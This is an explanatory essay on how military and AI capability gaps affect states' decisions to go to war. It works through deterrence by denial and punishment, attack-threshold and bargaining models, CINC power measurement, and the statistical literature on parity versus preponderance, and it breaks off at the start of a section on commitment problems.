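# How perceived gaps in military power and AI capability affect a rival's decision to use force

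## What does it mean for a power gap to deter?

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by making it expect that the attack will fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Much of the argument about how to deter well concerns the power gap, which is the difference in military capability between two rival states, either as an outsider would measure it or as one of the two perceives it. Rivals are at parity when their capabilities are roughly equal, and a rival has preponderance when it is clearly superior. An AI capability gap is the difference between two states in the AI systems they have or in the military use they make of them. It affects a rival's decision to go to war mainly through what the rival's leaders think it does to the power gap, now or some years later.

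A wide power gap gives the weaker state good reason to hold back, because it would probably lose, but for the same reason the stronger state has less to fear from a war, so the overall effect is not obvious. A state that is ahead now but expects to fall behind may also decide that if there is going to be a war, it should come soon. The political scientist John Mearsheimer (2018), in *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about his 1984 book of the same name, argues that a state with a huge advantage in forces and a wish to change the status quo is especially hard to deter. His example is Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939. Yet he also judges the United States unlikely to attack North Korea, which it far outclasses in both conventional and nuclear weapons, so the size of the gap alone cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

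Theorists disagree about the same question at the level of the whole international system. Balance-of-power theorists hold that concentrated power is dangerous and that rough equilibrium among the great powers keeps the peace. Power transition theorists hold that a dominant state steadies the system and that major war is most likely when a rising challenger is overtaking a declining leader. In *War and Peace*, a survey of research on the causes of war, Levy (2002) points out that the two camps mostly mean different things by power. Balance-of-power writers tend to mean armies on the European continent, while writers on dominance tend to mean finance, trade and navies, so both could be right about the kind of power they study. This also means that people who agree on every fact about two states can disagree about which is ahead, because they are comparing different kinds of power.

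### Denial, punishment and credibility

A defender can try to deter by denial, building enough military capability that an attack would probably fail. Or it can deter by punishment, threatening retaliation that would hurt the attacker even if the attack succeeded. The Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces the idea of denial to the political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1960 article "Deterrence and Power". In the Baltic states, denial would mean NATO keeping enough troops there to stop a Russian invasion, while punishment would mean striking Russian targets elsewhere after the invasion had begun.

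A much weaker state can seldom deter by denial, because that requires something close to the ability to win the defensive battle. It may still be able to punish an attacker, but a threat to punish is harder to believe. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, sets out the classic argument that an attacker can see the forces that would block it, but to estimate the punishment it must guess what the defender will choose to do later.

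Credibility is the rival's belief that the defender both can and will carry out its threat. *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025), a brief from the American think tank Defense Priorities, adds that the rival must also believe it will come to no harm if it holds back. An enormous lead can make the defender's threats very convincing, but it makes this second belief harder to sustain, because the rival could do little if the defender broke a promise of restraint.

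### The attack threshold

By the end of the 1950s analysts at RAND were writing the attacker's decision down as a comparison of payoffs. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, a paper that grew out of a lecture he gave in 1959, is an early example, with a choice between striking and waiting. The simplest model of this kind needs four quantities:

- p, the attacker's perceived chance of winning
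- G, the value it places on victory
- C, the cost of the war, which it pays whether it wins or loses
- S, the value of not fighting, meaning life under things as they are and as they are likely to become

If defeat is worth zero, an attack is worth p × G − C on average, and the state attacks when

p × G − C > S

Solving for p gives the attack threshold, the chance of success above which the state prefers attacking to leaving things as they are:

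p* = (S + C) / G

Suppose a state values victory at 100, peace at 40 and its losses from fighting at 30, in arbitrary units. It attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds the threshold of (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70. If it puts that chance at 0.55, it does not attack, because attacking is worth 55 − 30 = 25 to it and peace is worth 40. If the value of peace then falls to 10 and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to (10 + 30) / 100 = 0.40 and the state attacks. The power gap that deterred it before no longer does, though a gap wide enough to reduce its chance of winning to 0.35 still would.

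In this formula, making peace more bearable (adding a point to S) raises the threshold exactly as much as making war more painful (adding a point to C). Mazarr and colleagues reached a similar view after examining 39 cases since 1945 of American extended deterrence (attempts to protect an ally or another third country), along with four detailed case studies. They found that weakly motivated aggressors were easy to deter, that intensely motivated ones were sometimes impossible to deter, and that desperation seemed a more common motive than opportunism. However, the case studies deliberately left out situations in which the United States was far superior, so they are a poor guide to how a desperate state behaves when it faces a very wide gap.

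Deterrence can also fail because a change in one of the four quantities can change another. Suppose the defender arms, and its build-up cuts the attacker's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.45. If the attacker still values peace at 40, the defender is safer than before. But the attacker may read the build-up as preparation for bullying it later. If it then values peace at only 10, attacking is the better option at 45 − 30 = 15, and the build-up provokes an attack even though it made the defender harder to beat.

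The thresholds above simplify by valuing defeat at zero. If losing carries an extra penalty L, the threshold becomes (S + C + L) / (G + L). With L at 50, the two thresholds rise from 0.70 to 0.80 and from 0.40 to 0.60. Leaders have reason to count such a penalty because, as Michaels (2022) notes in *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions*, they worry about unrest at home if a war goes badly. He also notes the opposite case, in which a leader afraid of soon losing power starts a popular war to keep it. In that case, the fear makes peace less valuable to the leader.

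### The estimates belong to the attacker

All of these numbers are estimates made by the people deciding whether to attack. Even if a defender's excellent war games show that an invasion would fail, the other side won't be deterred unless it reaches the same conclusion. Mazarr and colleagues give the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 as an example of how wrong such judgements can be. Soviet leaders were so preoccupied with the danger of losing a client state that they played down the risks of invading. In the model's terms, they set S very low and C too low.

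The estimates also cover consequences beyond the battlefield. Michaels quotes Snyder's remark that deterrence depends on the "total cost-gain expectations of the party to be deterred" to dispute the common belief that wars follow mainly from a perceived military imbalance. His best evidence is the American debate over invading Cuba in October 1962. The United States had the forces to overthrow the Cuban government, but its leaders hesitated over casualties, world opinion, the difficulty of installing a new government in Havana and the chance that the Soviet Union would seize West Berlin in response.

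This is a good argument against treating military superiority as sufficient for war, but a much weaker one for thinking superiority does not matter. Michaels himself grants that superior forces at least give a state the option of attacking. The decision rule can accommodate his objection, since everything on the Americans' list belongs in C or reduces G. But C and G then become very hard for an outsider to estimate, and a model with two unobservable terms can explain almost any decision after the event. The rule is therefore more useful for seeing what would have to change for a given state to attack than for predicting whether it will.

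### When the attacker does not need to win the war

The chance of winning depends on what the attacker is trying to do, which is the basis of Mearsheimer's theory of conventional deterrence. He argues that deterrence is likely to fail if a state thinks it can win quickly and decisively, by what he calls a blitzkrieg, but likely to hold if the state can win only through a long war of attrition, even one it might well win in the end. He points to the autumn of 1939, when German generals who doubted they could win on the battlefield kept Hitler from attacking France straight after Poland. By the following May, Germany had a plan for a quick victory through the Ardennes, and it attacked.

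In 2018 he applied the same reasoning to AI and said he did not see it making conventional deterrence more or less likely to work, but he gave no argument for this. In the same interview he said he did not know whether cyberattacks on an army's communications would give an advantage to the side that struck first. AI's effect on deterrence may depend on questions like this.

A state can also attack without planning to defeat its rival. A speaker in acTVism's *Episode 1 Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026) describes a limited-aims strategy, in which the attacker conquers a small piece of the other side's territory and then defends it. Suppose a weak state gives itself a 0.2 chance of winning a full war. At the original values, an all-out attack is worth 20 − 30 = −10 to it, compared with 40 from peace. But if seizing and holding a disputed strip of land would be worth 60, cost 10 and have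 a 0.9 chance of working, that operation is worth 54 − 10 = 44. The weak state therefore attacks, even though it would probably lose a full war.

The margin in this example is thin. If the operation brings losses of 15 instead of 10, it is worth only 39 and the state does not launch it. Mearsheimer considers the strategy unattractive because limited wars tend to escalate and so usually bring heavier losses than expected. Egypt adopted it anyway against Israel in October 1973. In his account, political pressure for war outweighed poor military prospects, so the low value of peace contributed to the decision along with the modest aim.

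### Three things "the gap" can mean

When people say that a power gap deters or invites attack, they may be referring to its current size, how it is expected to change, or how much damage the weaker side can still inflict. Each affects a different part of a rival's decision about whether to use force.

The present size of the gap mostly affects p. This is what people usually mean by a power gap, but its size depends on what is compared. As Michaels observes, a state can have stronger forces at the point of attack but weaker forces overall, or fewer but better troops. The relevant comparison depends on the kind of war the attacker has in mind. For a limited seizure, it is the local balance of forces in the first days, while for a war of attrition it is closer to a comparison of whole economies.

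The expected change in the gap affects S, because the value of not fighting includes the future that follows. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger over the next few years may launch a preventive attack, fighting now before it loses its present strength. Levy's *Preventive War* describes this reasoning as "better now than later" and separates it from pre-emption. A pre-emptive attacker also thinks waiting is bad, but because it believes its rival is about to strike, within days. It wants the advantage of moving first, though it would rather have had no war at all.

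Pre-emptive wars seem to be rare. Dan Reiter, whose work Levy's survey discusses, found very few, including the First World War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Pre-emptive and preventive motives can be hard to tell apart, however, and much scholarship treats Germany's motive in 1914 as preventive. On this view, its leaders wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, and insisted on letting Russia mobilise first to shift the blame.

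It is doubtful that an expected shift in power is ever enough by itself to cause military action. Levy considers Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor the clearest case of military action with almost no other cause, but even there he thinks Israel would probably have held back if Egypt had been building the reactor. A growing rival lowers the value of peace most when the declining state already expects hostility from it. The rival could promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to that promise, which bargaining theorists call a commitment problem.

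C, the cost of fighting, depends partly on the damage the weaker side can still inflict, and a wide gap in forces may do little to reduce that damage. If victory is worth 100 and peace is worth 40, any cost above 60 pushes the threshold past 1, so even a state certain of winning does better by not attacking. Nuclear retaliation is the obvious way to impose such a cost, though how many weapons must survive an attack has to be calculated separately. Mearsheimer attributes American restraint towards North Korea partly to its arsenal, which he put at between 20 and 60 weapons that it could use against South Korea, Japan and the American forces and families living there. He also expected China to intervene if the United States invaded. American restraint also predates the weapons. North Korea had no nuclear arms when it seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 or shot down an EC-121 reconnaissance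 aircraft in 1969. The Johnson and Nixon administrations each considered attacking in response, but Michaels finds that they feared escalation on the peninsula while Vietnam was already tying down American forces.

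## Do wars happen more often between equals or between unequals?

Most wars are between unequal states or coalitions, a point Gibler (2017) credits to a colleague in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. However, most pairs of states are unequal, so a count of wars does not show which kind of pair is more likely to fight. Suppose there are 900 unequal pairs and 100 roughly equal ones, and that 18 wars break out among the unequal pairs and 6 among the equal ones. The unequal pairs have fought three times as many wars, but each had only a 2% chance of fighting, compared with 6% for each equal pair.

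Political scientists therefore mostly compare rates. Some ask how likely a pair of states is to start a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) in a given year. Others ask how often these disputes become wars. Parity could affect only one of these rates. For example, two equals might start disputes no more often than other pairs but find it harder to back down.

### Why the two theories expect opposite results

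*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains why many realists think parity keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists argue that without a world government, each state has to look after its own safety, and nobody can stop a state that gains preponderance from imposing its will on the rest. When two sides are equal, they expect neither to attack, because neither can count on an easy victory.

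The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed the opposite in 1958. In his power transition theory, which he later developed with Jacek Kugler, the dominant state uses its strength to build an international order that suits it. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes a pyramid in which satisfaction with that order falls from the few great powers at the top to the many weak states at the bottom. A weak state can do little about its dissatisfaction, but war becomes likely when a dissatisfied state grows nearly as strong as the dominant one. Either the challenger attacks or the declining leader strikes before it is overtaken.

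Both predictions follow from the attack threshold. Suppose for simplicity that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined strength. If both states have a threshold of 0.70, the result is the pattern that balance-of-power theorists describe. At parity, each state has a 0.50 chance of winning and neither attacks. If one becomes three times as strong as the other, its chance rises to 0.75 and it attacks.

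Now suppose that the leading state has too little to gain from war to attack at any odds, while the challenger is dissatisfied enough to attack once its chance of winning exceeds 0.40. When the challenger has a third of the leader's strength, its chance is 0.25 and it does not attack. At two-thirds, its chance reaches 0.40, and any further growth makes it attack. In this case, peace depends on the leader staying well ahead, as Organski expected. But the danger continues after the challenger draws level, because a dissatisfied state would be even more willing to attack if it became far stronger than its rival.

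The disagreement is therefore largely about who wants change. *Parity and War*, Kugler and Lemke's collection of work on Organski's theory, argues that preponderance preserves peace when the preponderant state supports the status quo. A separate argument, that parity is dangerous because it makes the winner hard to predict, does not require either side to be dissatisfied.

### How researchers measure power

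Many of the statistical studies use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which is part of Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. This data set covers every state in the international system from 1816 to 2022. For each year, the researchers work out what share of the world total a state has on six measures and take the average:

CINC = (total population share + urban population share + iron and steel share + energy share + military personnel share + military spending share) / 6

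A state would score 1 if it had all the world's people, soldiers and steel production. The United States in 1945 has the highest score in the data, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a software tool for loading the index.

The table works through the calculation for two invented states.

| Share of the world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 3% | 18% |
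| Urban population | 3% | 14% |
| Iron and steel production | 10% | 8% |
| Energy consumption | 10% | 8% |
| Military personnel | 4% | 9% |
| Military spending | 30% | 3% |
| **CINC score** | **0.10** | **0.10** |

A and B each score 0.10, so the ratio between them is 1, or exact parity, even though A spends ten times as much on its armed forces as B. If A closed its steelworks and bought its steel abroad, its score would fall to about 0.083 and B would appear to be 1.2 times as strong as A. The index leaves out nuclear weapons, military technology, the skill of an army, allies and the distance to the battlefield.

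The figures can also be wrong. An early version of the data listed 15.2 million Russian military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. Correcting this typing error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. A study using the old score would have treated Russia and a rival scoring 0.10 as roughly equal, although Russia was only half as strong by the corrected score.

The choice to give each component a weight of one-sixth isn't based on any theory of war. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Kitchen (2026) argues that any single score of national power has this problem, because things as different as people and steel have no common unit. To show how unreliable a proxy for power can be, he cites Nigeria, whose measured GDP rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when its statisticians updated their methods. He accepts that aggregate scores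 give theorists a useful baseline, but thinks they mislead governments that use them to judge what a state could do in a particular contest.

Population causes a more systematic error. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that the usual indicators exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries such as China and India because they ignore what a state must spend on policing, protecting and serving its own people. He prefers to subtract those costs. Such choices can determine whether a power transition appears to have happened. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, report that some analysts argue China has already overtaken the United States in relative capabilities, while others argue it is unlikely to do so this century.

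A more direct test of whether the index captures military strength is whether the side with the higher score tends to win. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the standard capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. Part of the reason could be that states sure to lose give way early, leaving disputes in which the ratio is a poor guide. But Carroll and Kenkel also used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted the outcomes about ten times as well. At least some of the fault must therefore lie in how the ratio combines the data. This weakens every study that relies on the ratio, whichever side the study supports.

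### What the studies found

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, called the evidence equivocal, citing Siverson and Tennefoss for the view that an even distribution of power is more stable, and Kim and Moul for the view that preponderance is. Randolph Siverson and Michael Sullivan had reviewed the field in 1983 and concluded that the results depended on research design. Researchers have to decide whether to study great powers or all states, whether to add allies' forces to each side, and whether to count every year or only crises. Each decision changes which pairs count as equal and which wars are in the sample.

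In 1976, Erich Weede claimed that only overwhelming superiority, of about ten to one, substantially reduces the risk of war. He tested this version of the preponderance argument on neighbouring Asian states in the 1950s and 1960s, where he thought conflicts of interest were especially hard to reconcile and no multilateral arrangement existed to defuse them. The data mostly supported him, but the results were statistically significant only when he combined the power ratio with other explanatory variables.

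Even if the ten-to-one figure is right, such a gap may not deter anyone. Under the simple assumption above, the weaker state has a 9% chance of winning and the stronger one a 91% chance. The weaker state's caution explains why it does not attack, but not why the stronger one doesn't. The stronger state may have no quarrel with its neighbour, or the neighbour may give it whatever it asks for. A data set of wars records both cases as peace, even though a small state that surrenders territory under threat has not successfully deterred its neighbour.

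In a 1993 study, Daniel Geller looked only at states that were already rivals. Across 456 disputes, he found that war was about twice as likely when the rivals were equal in power, or becoming more equal, as when they were unequal or becoming less equal. This is probably the clearest effect size in the older literature, but it is relative. If 5% of disputes between unequal rivals became wars, the figure for equal rivals would be 10%, and nine in ten of their disputes would still end without war. His sample is also better evidence of which disputes escalate than of which states get into disputes.

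The case that parity makes war more likely looks stronger for great powers. Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, argued that earlier researchers had distorted the evidence by treating each pair of states in isolation, overlooking geography and alliances, and mixing ordinary military balances with nuclear ones. After correcting for these problems, he found very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were already in dispute. The corrections are sensible, and leaving out alliances would be a serious mistake in a study of 1914. But there have been few great powers and few wars between them, so a few judgements about who was allied with whom can greatly affect the result.

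Testing power transition theory also requires a measure of dissatisfaction, which is much harder to observe than steel production. Lemke and Werner (1996), in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, treated an extraordinary military build-up by the challenger, larger than the dominant state's, as a sign that it was committed to changing the existing order. They also applied the theory to local hierarchies, because a regional power may care more about the order around it than about the global order led by the strongest state. Among major powers and a subset of minor ones, the probability of war rose significantly when the rivals reached parity and when the challenger's build-up exceeded the dominant state's.

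But states also arm because they are afraid or already expect a war. A build-up before a war may therefore mean that the challenger wanted change, or only that both sides expected to fight. The finding is useful as a warning sign either way, but it is weaker evidence that dissatisfaction and parity together cause war.

Fogg's MIT master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), extended the theory to nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, with more than 571,000 observations. He found that faster shifts in relative power were associated with a higher probability of war, and that the state seeking change usually did not provoke the war. The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because France and Germany in 1905 and in 1906 are separate rows in such a data set, even though the second row adds little information.

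### When both states are large

Power ratios also leave out the absolute size of the two states. Two microstates can be as evenly matched as two superpowers, but larger states have more means and more reasons to fight. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) represents this with a "gravity model", by analogy with the attraction between two masses. Hegre reports that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in statistical studies of pairs of states, and that most studies fail to account properly for size.

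When he did account for it, unequal pairs still appeared less prone to conflict. But power itself raised the risk, by enough that an increase in one country's power made conflict more likely overall. A simplified formula shows how both can be true. Let A be the strength of the stronger state and B that of the weaker, and suppose

risk ∝ (A × B)^a / (A / B)^b

The top of the fraction says that risk grows with the size of both states, and the bottom says that it shrinks as the gap widens. Rearranging gives

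risk ∝ A^(a − b) × B^(a + b)

If a is larger than b, an increase in either state's power raises the risk. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, doubling the stronger state's power multiplies the risk by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23%. If the weaker state doubles its power without overtaking the stronger one, the risk is multiplied by 2^0.7, an increase of about 62%.

On Hegre's evidence, a state that arms to extend its lead raises its risk of conflict, because the added power brings more risk than the wider gap removes. A comparison of different pairs of states might show that unequal pairs are more peaceful, but it would not show what happens when one state adds to its own power. The pacifying effect of inequality is therefore not a reason to build up. Hegre's data show an average tendency across many countries, so a particular state may still deter a particular rival by arming.

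### Strength at the place where the fighting would happen

A state's power weakens with distance from home. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient. If a state is four times as strong as its rival but can bring only a quarter of its strength to the rival's border, the two are equally strong there, even though the national ratio is still four to one. Two states with equal national power may also be badly mismatched in a war fought close to one of them.

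*Power, Parity, and Place*, published online in 2025 and in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in April 2026, puts the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's power with distance, at the centre of the debate. It argues that studies that ignore this gradient misjudge the relative power of the states they compare. It also notes that there is still no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarised disputes. That is striking after half a century of statistical work, but it makes sense if researchers assigned the wrong power ratio to many of the pairs of states in their data.

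Researchers have tried to correct for distance before. Lemke and Werner reduced each state's capabilities according to how far its forces would have to travel and how many miles a day they could cover over the terrain at the time. Fogg says the sources for those travel speeds included missionary records. These corrections also require judgement, and Fogg objects that Lemke's later maps put China and India in separate regional hierarchies because of the Himalayas, although they fought a war across those mountains in 1962.

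Paul Huth's 1988 study of 58 cases of extended deterrence found that success depended more on the forces the defender could deploy locally and quickly than on the overall military balance. This fits Mearsheimer's argument that attackers look for a quick victory, since a large steel industry is of little help to a defender who loses the disputed territory in a week.

### Does parity cause the wars?

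Even if equal pairs do fight more often, making a pair less equal would not necessarily prevent a war. Two states with a bitter territorial dispute will each arm to avoid falling behind, which may bring them to parity, while states with nothing to fight about have no reason to match each other's forces. If the two rivals later fight, a researcher will find a war between equals, even though the dispute caused both the equality and the war.

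Gibler raises a related objection in a 2017 study. He argues that states enter the international system in geographic clusters, so neighbours tend to form at about the same time and develop under similar conditions. They therefore end up with similar capabilities, and the differences between them change little afterwards. If something about those shared beginnings also makes them prone to conflict (perhaps unsettled borders), parity and conflict will occur together without either causing the other. He tested this using several indicators of the conditions under which states entered the system. Controlling for any one of them eliminated the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001. He found no relationship between parity and wars in the same period.

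Gibler's result is the most serious challenge to the claim that parity causes conflict. It also weakens the evidence from large samples like Fogg's, because if capability differences are mostly static, the hundreds of thousands of yearly observations contain far less independent information than their number suggests. A defender of power transition theory could reply that if parity hardly changes after a pair of states begins, a control for how the pair began will absorb some of parity's own effect. This reply has some merit, but it implies that the data cannot separate the two explanations very well. Gibler's result also covers all kinds of states, so it does not directly refute Moul's finding about great powers, whose relative strength has sometimes changed a great deal.

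### Why there is no single safe ratio

Weede's ten-to-one ratio is the closest this literature comes to a threshold. It is based on one region over two decades, and a national ratio of ten to one could be much smaller where the fighting would take place. Geller's and Moul's results suggest that, among states already in a serious dispute, war is more likely when the two sides are nearly equal, but neither study identifies a ratio at which the risk disappears.

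A better measure of power may not produce such a ratio either, because the effect of a gap depends on which side is unhappy with the existing distribution of benefits. When Carroll and Kenkel used their improved measure to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues, they reversed its original conclusion. They found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smallest share of the benefits had a preponderance of power. This suggests that a three-to-one advantage is reassuring if the stronger state likes the existing arrangement but alarming if it resents it. A study that averages the two cases could find that the ratio hardly matters.

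States also differ in how likely victory must be before they attack. Suppose half of all dissatisfied challengers would attack once their chance of winning reached 0.40, and the other half only at 0.80. Between those values, 50% of challengers would attack, but no individual challenger would have a 50% probability of attacking. With many different thresholds in the sample, the risk of attack would appear to rise gradually, and a government could not tell from the curve when a particular rival would attack.

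In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke argues that uncertainty is a necessary condition of war, so observable facts can help identify which states might fight but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which of their crises become wars. This may be too pessimistic about crises in which one side has firmly decided on war, but it is a good reason to doubt that a more accurate count of soldiers and steel would reveal the missing threshold.

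Leaders' estimates of their chances of winning can also change while the material ratio stays the same. For example, Germany's new plan for a quick victory over France in 1940 would not have changed its CINC score.

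## Why would two states fight over a gap that both can see?

The attack threshold treats the value of not fighting as fixed, but a rival that would also suffer in a war has a reason to raise that value by offering territory, trade or a change of policy. If the offer is good enough, the other side does better by accepting it than by attacking. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) built his theory of war on this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Because fighting is costly, two states that go to war must have missed some agreement that would have left both better off. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both that one side expected to gain from it and what stopped the two sides from making a deal.

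### The bargain that both sides should prefer

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p. War causes losses of a to A and b to B, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − a to A and (1 − p) − b to B.

Now suppose they agree that A gets a share x and B gets the rest. A prefers this to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both therefore prefer the agreement if

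p − a < x < p + b

In Fearon's example, the prize is $100, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and war costs each side $20. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so any split that gives one side between $30 and $70 is better for both than fighting.

If A becomes much stronger and its chance of winning rises to 80%, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B. The range of acceptable shares for A now runs from $60 to $100. It has moved in A's favour but is still $40 wide, because its width is the combined cost of the war, which does not depend on A's chance of winning. If A grows stronger still, the range narrows because A cannot get more than the whole $100, but a bargain remains possible as long as war costs A something.

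If both sides know the power gap and expect it to last, its size gives them no reason to fight. It only affects how much each of them gets. The weaker state avoids invasion in this model, but only by giving up most of what its rival wants.

The result depends on three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know what it is. They must not enjoy gambling with the stakes, so they like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. And the prize must be divisible into shares of any size.

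### When power and benefits do not match

Powell used a bargaining model to re-examine the dispute over whether parity or preponderance keeps the peace. He found that stability is greatest when the existing division of benefits matches the division that force would be expected to produce. Neither side of the dispute had predicted this result, and it could explain why their statistical studies disagree.

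Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 10. If A has a 75% chance of winning and already holds 75, war is worth 65 to A and 15 to B, less than each has, so neither wants to attack. If the two are equally strong but A holds only 20, war is worth 40 to A, twice what it has, so A would rather fight even though there is no gap in power. The results are reversed if A holds 50 in both cases. With a 75% chance of winning, A would rather fight, because war is still worth 65 to it. At equal strength, war is worth 40 to each side, so neither wants to fight.

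States can settle a mismatch without war. When the equal states start with A holding 20, B could give A another 25. A would then have 45 and B would have 55, and both would do better than by fighting. But B has to decide how much to concede, and it may offer too little. If benefits already match power, neither side can credibly threaten to attack, so neither has to decide how much to concede.

Sometimes the peacetime division cannot adjust quickly, because it depends on institutions that are hard to change. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, model this case. Let m be A's chance of winning a war and s its share of resources in peacetime, with m larger than s. In each period, the cost of war is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and both sides observe it before deciding whether to fight. A attacks if m minus the cost is more than s, or in other words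 if the cost is below m − s. The probability of war is therefore

m − s

If A has a 0.60 chance of winning but a peacetime share of only 0.35, the probability of war in the model is 0.25, the difference between the two. This equality depends on the model's assumption about costs, so it isn't a formula for forecasting war. Herrera and colleagues also show that forward-looking states can be more willing to fight, because victory brings influence and military strength that they can use later. They report correlations from wars between states that are consistent with their theory, but these do not show that the mismatch caused the wars.

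### Private information and reasons to bluff

The first way bargaining can fail is that the two sides have different estimates of who would win. The historian Geoffrey Blainey claimed that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". To see when this prevents a deal, let p be A's estimate of its own chance of winning and r be B's estimate of its own chance. A won't accept less than p − a and B won't accept less than r − b. No agreement can satisfy both if these minimums add up to more than the whole prize, which happens when

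p + r − 1 > a + b

Two states are jointly overconfident when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1. They can still reach a deal if war would cost them enough, and the more it would cost, the more overconfident they can be. In Fearon's example, the prize is worth $100 and war would cost the two states a combined $40. If each puts its chance of winning at 0.65, each holds out for $45, which leaves $10 to bargain over. If each puts its chance at 0.75, each holds out for $55 and no deal is possible.

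Blainey blamed this optimism on national moods and a refusal to face reality. Military analysts could also reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Fearon thinks both happen, but he asks whether fully rational leaders could disagree. He argues that they could only if they had different information, such as knowledge of their own war plans, the real quality of their army or an ally's promises. Each government should still realise that the other has secrets too and be less sure of its own estimate. Both could gain by sharing what they know, so something must prevent them from doing so.

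Fearon argues that states have reasons to mislead each other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Japan, for example, could hardly have explained to Russia how it planned to win the war of 1904 without making the plan less likely to work.

A has little reason to believe B when B merely says it is strong, because if saying so led A to demand less, B would say it whether or not it was true. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputation on standing firm. Such steps can make a threat more credible, but they also make it harder to back down, so they can raise the risk of war.

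Lindsey (2015) is less pessimistic, arguing in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that leaders have often found easy ways to reveal their capabilities credibly. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for instance, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of Germany's secret treaty with Austria. That is a fair objection, but a plan for a surprise attack, unlike an alliance, may not work once the rival learns of it. Private information is therefore probably most dangerous when a state's strength depends on surprise.

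States may also create uncertainty on purpose. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* describes models in which two states start with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each state has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

AI could make such disagreements more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could go to war with both believing they had a good chance of winning. They add that secret cyberattacks might have compromised one side without its knowledge before the confrontation began. The attacker would find it hard to prove this advantage without giving the other side a chance to remove it.

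### Fighting despite agreement about relative strength

States can agree exactly on the power gap and still fight, so Blainey's claim is too strong. Suppose both know that A has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that war would cost A 10. War would cost B either 10 or 40, and A thinks the two are equally likely. To avoid war, B will concede up to 60 if its cost is low and up to 90 if its cost is high.

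A can demand 60 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 90, B is equally likely to give in or fight. If B fights, A ends up with 50 − 10 = 40. Demanding 90 gets A (90 + 40) / 2 = 65 on average, so A demands 90 and accepts a 50% chance of war. If A lost 25 rather than 10 by fighting, demanding 90 would get it only 57.5 on average, and it would demand 60.

Fey and Ramsay (2011) note that some researchers use this kind of model with uncertainty about costs, while others use it with uncertainty about the chance of victory. The difference matters for a power gap because B's low costs affect A only by making B more willing to fight, whereas if B is stronger than A thinks, A is also less likely to win.

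Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, took the second approach and connected it to parity. He used a bargaining model and statistical tests to argue that differences in what the two sides know are greatest near parity, which makes conflict more likely there. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose again that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined strength, and that B is secretly 20% stronger than A believes. If A thinks they are equal, it estimates its chance at 0.50, but the true figure is 1 / 2.2, or about 0.45. If A thinks it is nine times as strong, it estimates 0.90, but the true figure is about 0.88. The same mistake about B's strength makes A's estimate more than twice as inaccurate at parity as when A thinks it is nine times as strong.

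However, two equal states can be uncertain who would win a war and still agree on the odds. If both know that each has an even chance, this does not stop them from reaching a deal. It may even help, because cautious leaders dislike risking everything they have on even odds. Uncertainty therefore makes parity dangerous only if the two sides know different things. Chicago Policy Review's *Power Parity* describes the belief that uncertainty between equals makes conflict more likely as a consensus that held until recently.

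Private information is also a poor explanation for some wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in the standard models, where war happens only because of uncertainty, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always prefer to satisfy it, however large the concession. But in 1939, Britain's leaders became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of Hitler's aims. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because after several years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do.

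### When the rising state cannot bind itself

The commitment problem, a rising state's inability to bind itself to restraint, can cause war even if neither side has any secrets.

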